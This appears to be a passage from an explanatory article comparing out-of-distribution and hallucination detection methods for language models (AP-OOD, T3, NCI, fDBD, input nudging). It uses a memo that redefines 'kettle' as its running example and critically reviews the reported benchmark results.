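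A normal distribution is a reasonable approximation for some embeddings, though real hidden states don't follow it exactly. Ganguly and colleagues found that the distances of 10,000 safe texts from their average closely matched the curve expected for a normal distribution in 1,024 dimensions. Most texts were at nearly the same distance, forming something like a hollow shell around the average.

Using the last token's hidden state instead avoids the averaging, but that state contains information from earlier tokens only if attention has moved it there. Probes that used the last token to detect lies told earlier in a conversation did badly.

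### Learning which tokens to weigh

Hofmann and colleagues designed AP-OOD to keep the information that averaging loses. They illustrate the problem with texts of two tokens each. In ordinary texts, the tokens are near $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, while in unfamiliar texts they are near $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Both kinds of text average to about $(0, 0)$, so no distance between averages can separate them, even though their tokens are in clearly different positions.

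AP-OOD replaces the average with attention pooling. A learned vector $w$, called a query, decides how much weight each token gets:

$$\bar{h}_w = \sum_t a_t h_t, \qquad a_t = \text{softmax}_t(\beta\, w \cdot h_t)$$

When $\beta$ is 0, every token has equal weight. As $\beta$ rises, the tokens that point most strongly along $w$ dominate. The method uses $M$ queries and compares each pooled vector with $\mu_w$, the result of pooling all the tokens of all the training texts in the same way:

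$$d^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \left( w_j \cdot \bar{h}_{w_j} - w_j \cdot \mu_{w_j} \right)^2$$

With $\beta = 0$ and as many queries as dimensions, this is the squared Mahalanobis distance. Training keeps the language model frozen and adjusts the queries to make the distance small for ordinary texts. That objective alone would shrink every query to zero, so the loss also rewards longer queries. The full method allows several queries per term.

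In the main experiment, they used PEGASUS, a summarisation model fine-tuned on BBC articles. They trained AP-OOD on the encoder's vectors for 100,000 of those articles, without any examples of unfamiliar text, and gave it about as many parameters as a covariance matrix has entries. The table shows AUROCs for four kinds of unfamiliar input.

| Unfamiliar texts | Mahalanobis on averages | Nearest neighbours on averages | AP-OOD |
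|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and *Daily Mail* articles | 0.690 | 0.543 | 0.975 |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 0.864 | 0.738 | 0.985 |
| Reddit posts | 0.986 | 0.945 | 0.999 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.998 |

AP-OOD helped most where the texts were most alike, as we would expect if averaging was hiding the differences. But we don't know which tokens led to the improvement. A news article can contain phrases that identify its source, such as the outlet's name, and these are easier to recognise than a new sense of an ordinary word.

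The gains were much smaller in translation. AP-OOD's average AUROC over eight kinds of unfamiliar text was 0.748, compared with 0.710 for Mahalanobis distance. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary sentences, AP-OOD also accepted about 75% of unfamiliar sentences. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that a method that scores well on particular datasets may not be able to detect unfamiliar text in general.

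Attention pooling could make the kettle memo much easier to detect, or it could make it harder. If $\beta\, w \cdot h$ is 3 higher for the thirty "kettle" vectors than for the other tokens, their combined weight rises from 6% to 56%, and the pooled vector moves by $0.56d$ instead of $0.06d$. If it is 3 lower, their weight falls to 0.3%. AP-OOD learns its queries from ordinary texts, so its training doesn't ensure that any query will give more weight to tokens with the new sense.

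The detector can also learn from examples of unfamiliar text. In the summarisation experiment, it improved as the researchers supplied more examples, up to 10,000. A company could try training it on memos that give other common words new meanings ("saucer" for an invoice, say) and then testing it on "kettle".

### Modelling acceptable prompts

Trust the Typical, or T3, applies distance methods to safety. It learns only from acceptable examples, about 40,000 prompts and instructions from three public collections, and flags anything unlike them. Most safety filters instead learn to recognise harmful prompts from examples of such prompts.

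T3 uses three separate sentence encoders, each of which turns a prompt into one vector, so it doesn't read the hidden states of the chatbot it protects. For each encoder, it computes four features of a new prompt from the prompt's neighbours. It draws a ball around each safe prompt that reaches to that prompt's $k$-th nearest safe neighbour.

- Precision records whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls.
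- Density counts how many of them it falls inside.
- Recall uses a ball around the new prompt, which reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts in the test, and measures the share of safe prompts inside.
- Coverage records whether that ball contains any safe prompt at all.

This gives twelve numbers per prompt. A second model, fitted only on safe prompts, estimates how unusual the combination is. For this model, the researchers tried a mixture of normal distributions and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the safe examples. Because recall and coverage depend on the other prompts in the test, the same prompt could get a different score in a different batch.

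The table compares the support-vector version with DuoGuard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful text.

| Harmful texts | AUROC, T3 | AUROC, DuoGuard |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.994 | 0.827 |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 0.824 |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 0.801 |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 0.853 |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 0.842 |

T3 did very well on toxic posts and on some direct requests for harm. It did badly on XSTest, which contains harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording. The mixture version scored higher on the last two sets (0.728 and 0.679), but still lower than DuoGuard.

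Ganguly and colleagues emphasise how few safe prompts T3 flags. With a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful texts in OffensEval, it flagged 2.0% of safe prompts. They call this a 37-fold improvement on the best baseline, but that figure compares T3 with DuoGuard, which flagged 75.2%. Perspective API, a commercial toxicity service, flagged 51.7% in the same results, so the improvement on the best competitor was about 26-fold. On another set of toxic comments, Perspective API did slightly better than T3.

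A larger problem is that the safe examples came from the researchers' own collection and the harmful ones from each benchmark. A detector that only recognised the difference in source would score highly, much as RoBERTa did with newsgroup posts. For instance, T3 scored 0.998 on violations of workplace policies, but we can't infer from this whether it would have accepted harmless prompts about workplaces. When Ganguly and colleagues took both kinds of text from a single dataset of preferred and rejected chatbot replies, T3 and every other method scored about 0.5. They attribute this to toxic material in the preferred replies, which made the two kinds hard to separate.

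T3 detected one attack that disguises harmful requests as questions from a student, with an AUROC of 0.98. So it can sometimes detect harmful requests despite innocent wording, at least when the safe examples are clean.

T3 as trained might well flag the finance memo, because a 500-token business document differs from most of the instructions in its reference collection. It would probably also flag the same memo with "contract" in place of "kettle".

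### Distance from a decision boundary

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues use OOD scores to detect hallucinations, which they define as incorrect responses. They treat next-token prediction as classification, with one class per vocabulary token. They then measure how firmly the final hidden state $z$ supports the most likely token $\hat{c}$. The logit for a token $c$ is $w_c \cdot z$, where $w_c$ is its row in the unembedding matrix, plus a bias in some models.

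One of their scores, NCI, uses the cosine between $w_{\hat{c}}$ and the hidden state after subtracting the average hidden state in training. They can't compute that average, so they replace it with the point where the scores of all tokens vary least. In a model without biases, this point is simply zero, and NCI reduces to

$$s_{\text{NCI}} = \frac{w_{\hat{c}} \cdot z}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

The other score, fDBD, estimates how far the hidden state would have to move before another token became equally likely. In a model without biases, and with the average again set to zero, the score for one alternative $c$ is

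$$s_{\text{fDBD}} = \frac{(w_{\hat{c}} - w_c) \cdot z}{\lVert w_{\hat{c}} - w_c \rVert \, \lVert z \rVert}$$

Suppose the hidden state is $(3, 4)$, the output vector for "lapses" is $(2, 1)$ and the one for "whistles" is $(1, 1)$. Then "lapses" scores 10 and "whistles" scores 7. Moving the hidden state by 3, to $(0, 4)$, would make the scores equal. The hidden state has length 5, so fDBD is $3/5 = 0.6$, while NCI is 2. The method averages the score over the alternatives it considers and then over all the tokens in the response, and low values suggest an error.

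Both scores were tested on one set of commonsense questions (CSQA) and two sets of mathematics questions (GSM8K and AQuA). Semantic entropy, included for comparison, measures disagreement among several answers to the same question.

| Model | Questions | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | NCI | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | CSQA | 0.632 | 0.606 | 0.661 | 0.692 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 0.696 | 0.644 | 0.763 | 0.764 |
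| Llama-3.2-3B | AQuA | 0.729 | 0.647 | 0.744 | 0.762 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | CSQA | 0.619 | 0.591 | 0.716 | 0.725 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GSM8K | 0.715 | 0.668 | 0.758 | 0.772 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | AQuA | 0.717 | 0.696 | 0.782 | 0.782 |

The new scores consistently outperformed perplexity. They take almost no compute and need only one answer and no reference texts. But with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78, they still miss many errors. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues also note that the advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long.

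These figures measure how well a score separates wrong answers from right ones, not how well it detects unfamiliar questions. For the memo, detecting wrong answers could be more useful, since a reader mainly wants to know whether the model's answer about kettles is correct. However, both scores rely on the model being less certain when it is wrong. When models misread redefined words without being given the definition, neither stated confidence nor disagreement among answers separated right answers from wrong ones well, and these scores could easily have the same problem.

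### Nudging the input

A forum post, *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution given only model weights*, proposes another way to do without reference data. The idea is to change an input slightly and measure how much some layer's output changes. If $f(x)$ is the output and $\epsilon$ is a small change, the measure is

$$\cos\left(f(x),\, f(x + \epsilon)\right)$$

The post's author argues that a model devotes more of its representation space to inputs that mattered in training and "pinches" other inputs into less. If so, a small change to an unfamiliar input should have little effect, leaving the cosine close to 1. The author tested this on an image model, using photographs and scribbled-on copies.

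A common operation in neural networks, which replaces negative numbers with zero, could cause pinching. Suppose its input is $(3, -2)$ and a nudge adds 0.5 to the second number. The output is $(3, 0)$ with or without the nudge, so the cosine between the two outputs is 1. If the input is $(3, 2)$, the same nudge changes the output from $(3, 2)$ to $(3, 2.5)$, and the cosine is 0.994. But this difference doesn't show that $(3, -2)$ was rarer in training. One commenter made essentially this objection, that a model could respond quickly to some familiar inputs and slowly to others. The commenter also found the differences small and hard to judge from four images.

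Others pointed to existing research, including methods based on gradients, and suggested training an autoencoder on the training set and measuring how badly it reconstructs a new input. The author replied that these methods need data, labels or a loss function, whereas the proposal needs only the model. This is an advantage, but academic researchers had also considered working with only the model, for example in *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning* (2021).

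The author says that another user replicated the method in language models, but there are no results to evaluate. Related findings are not encouraging. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues cite earlier work in which incorrect responses were more sensitive than correct ones to noise in the middle layers. This suggests that we can't assume low sensitivity is the sign of unfamiliar text, though it doesn't refute the proposal, because an incorrect response isn't the same as an unfamiliar input. The research organisation EleutherAI tried adding noise to a model's weights instead of its inputs, and found that this wasn't competitive at detecting anomalous data.

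The method is also harder to apply to text, because a token can't be changed slightly. A researcher would have to slightly change the token embeddings instead, which creates inputs that no text could produce. In a layer where all hidden states lie in a narrow cone, the cosine similarity would also stay close to 1 whether or not the input was familiar.

### Which detectors might notice "kettle"

Nobody has tested these detectors on a text like the finance memo, so the results in the table are inferred. These inferences are based on the assumptions that any method needing a reference collection uses the company's old memos, and that the new memo resembles them except in the meaning of "kettle".

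| Method | Would it notice the new sense? |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on averages | Almost certainly not |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance on averages | Probably not |
| Nearest neighbours or cosine on whole texts | Probably not |
| AP-OOD | Possibly, if a query gives "kettle" enough weight |
| T3 | Probably not, since each encoder gives one vector per text |
| NCI and fDBD | Only if the model is unsure of its answers |
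| Nudging the input | Unknown |
| Comparing each "kettle" with earlier uses of "kettle" | Most likely of these |

The last method keeps individual hidden states, so the other 470 tokens can't dilute the difference. It also compares "kettle" only with earlier uses of "kettle", which makes an unfamiliar meaning easier to detect. In the two-dimensional example from the beginning, "kettle" had the vector $(4, 3)$ in a recipe and $(0, 5)$ in the memo, while "contract" had $(-3, 4)$. If the detector searches all the stored tokens, the closest match for the memo's "kettle" is "contract", with a cosine similarity of 0.8, and the word looks fairly normal. If it searches only earlier uses of "kettle", the best match has a similarity of 0.6.

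This method requires old texts that use the word in its ordinary sense, and a finance department's memos may include very few. A new topic can also change a word's hidden state without changing its meaning, so the method might wrongly flag a report on kettle safety.

A researcher could check for this by replacing "kettle" throughout the memo with "retainer", which already has a financial sense, and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. They would then score both versions, comparing each word with its own earlier uses. If both words were equally far from their earlier uses, the detector would be responding to the subject of the memo. If only "kettle" was far from its earlier uses, the new sense would be the more likely explanation.
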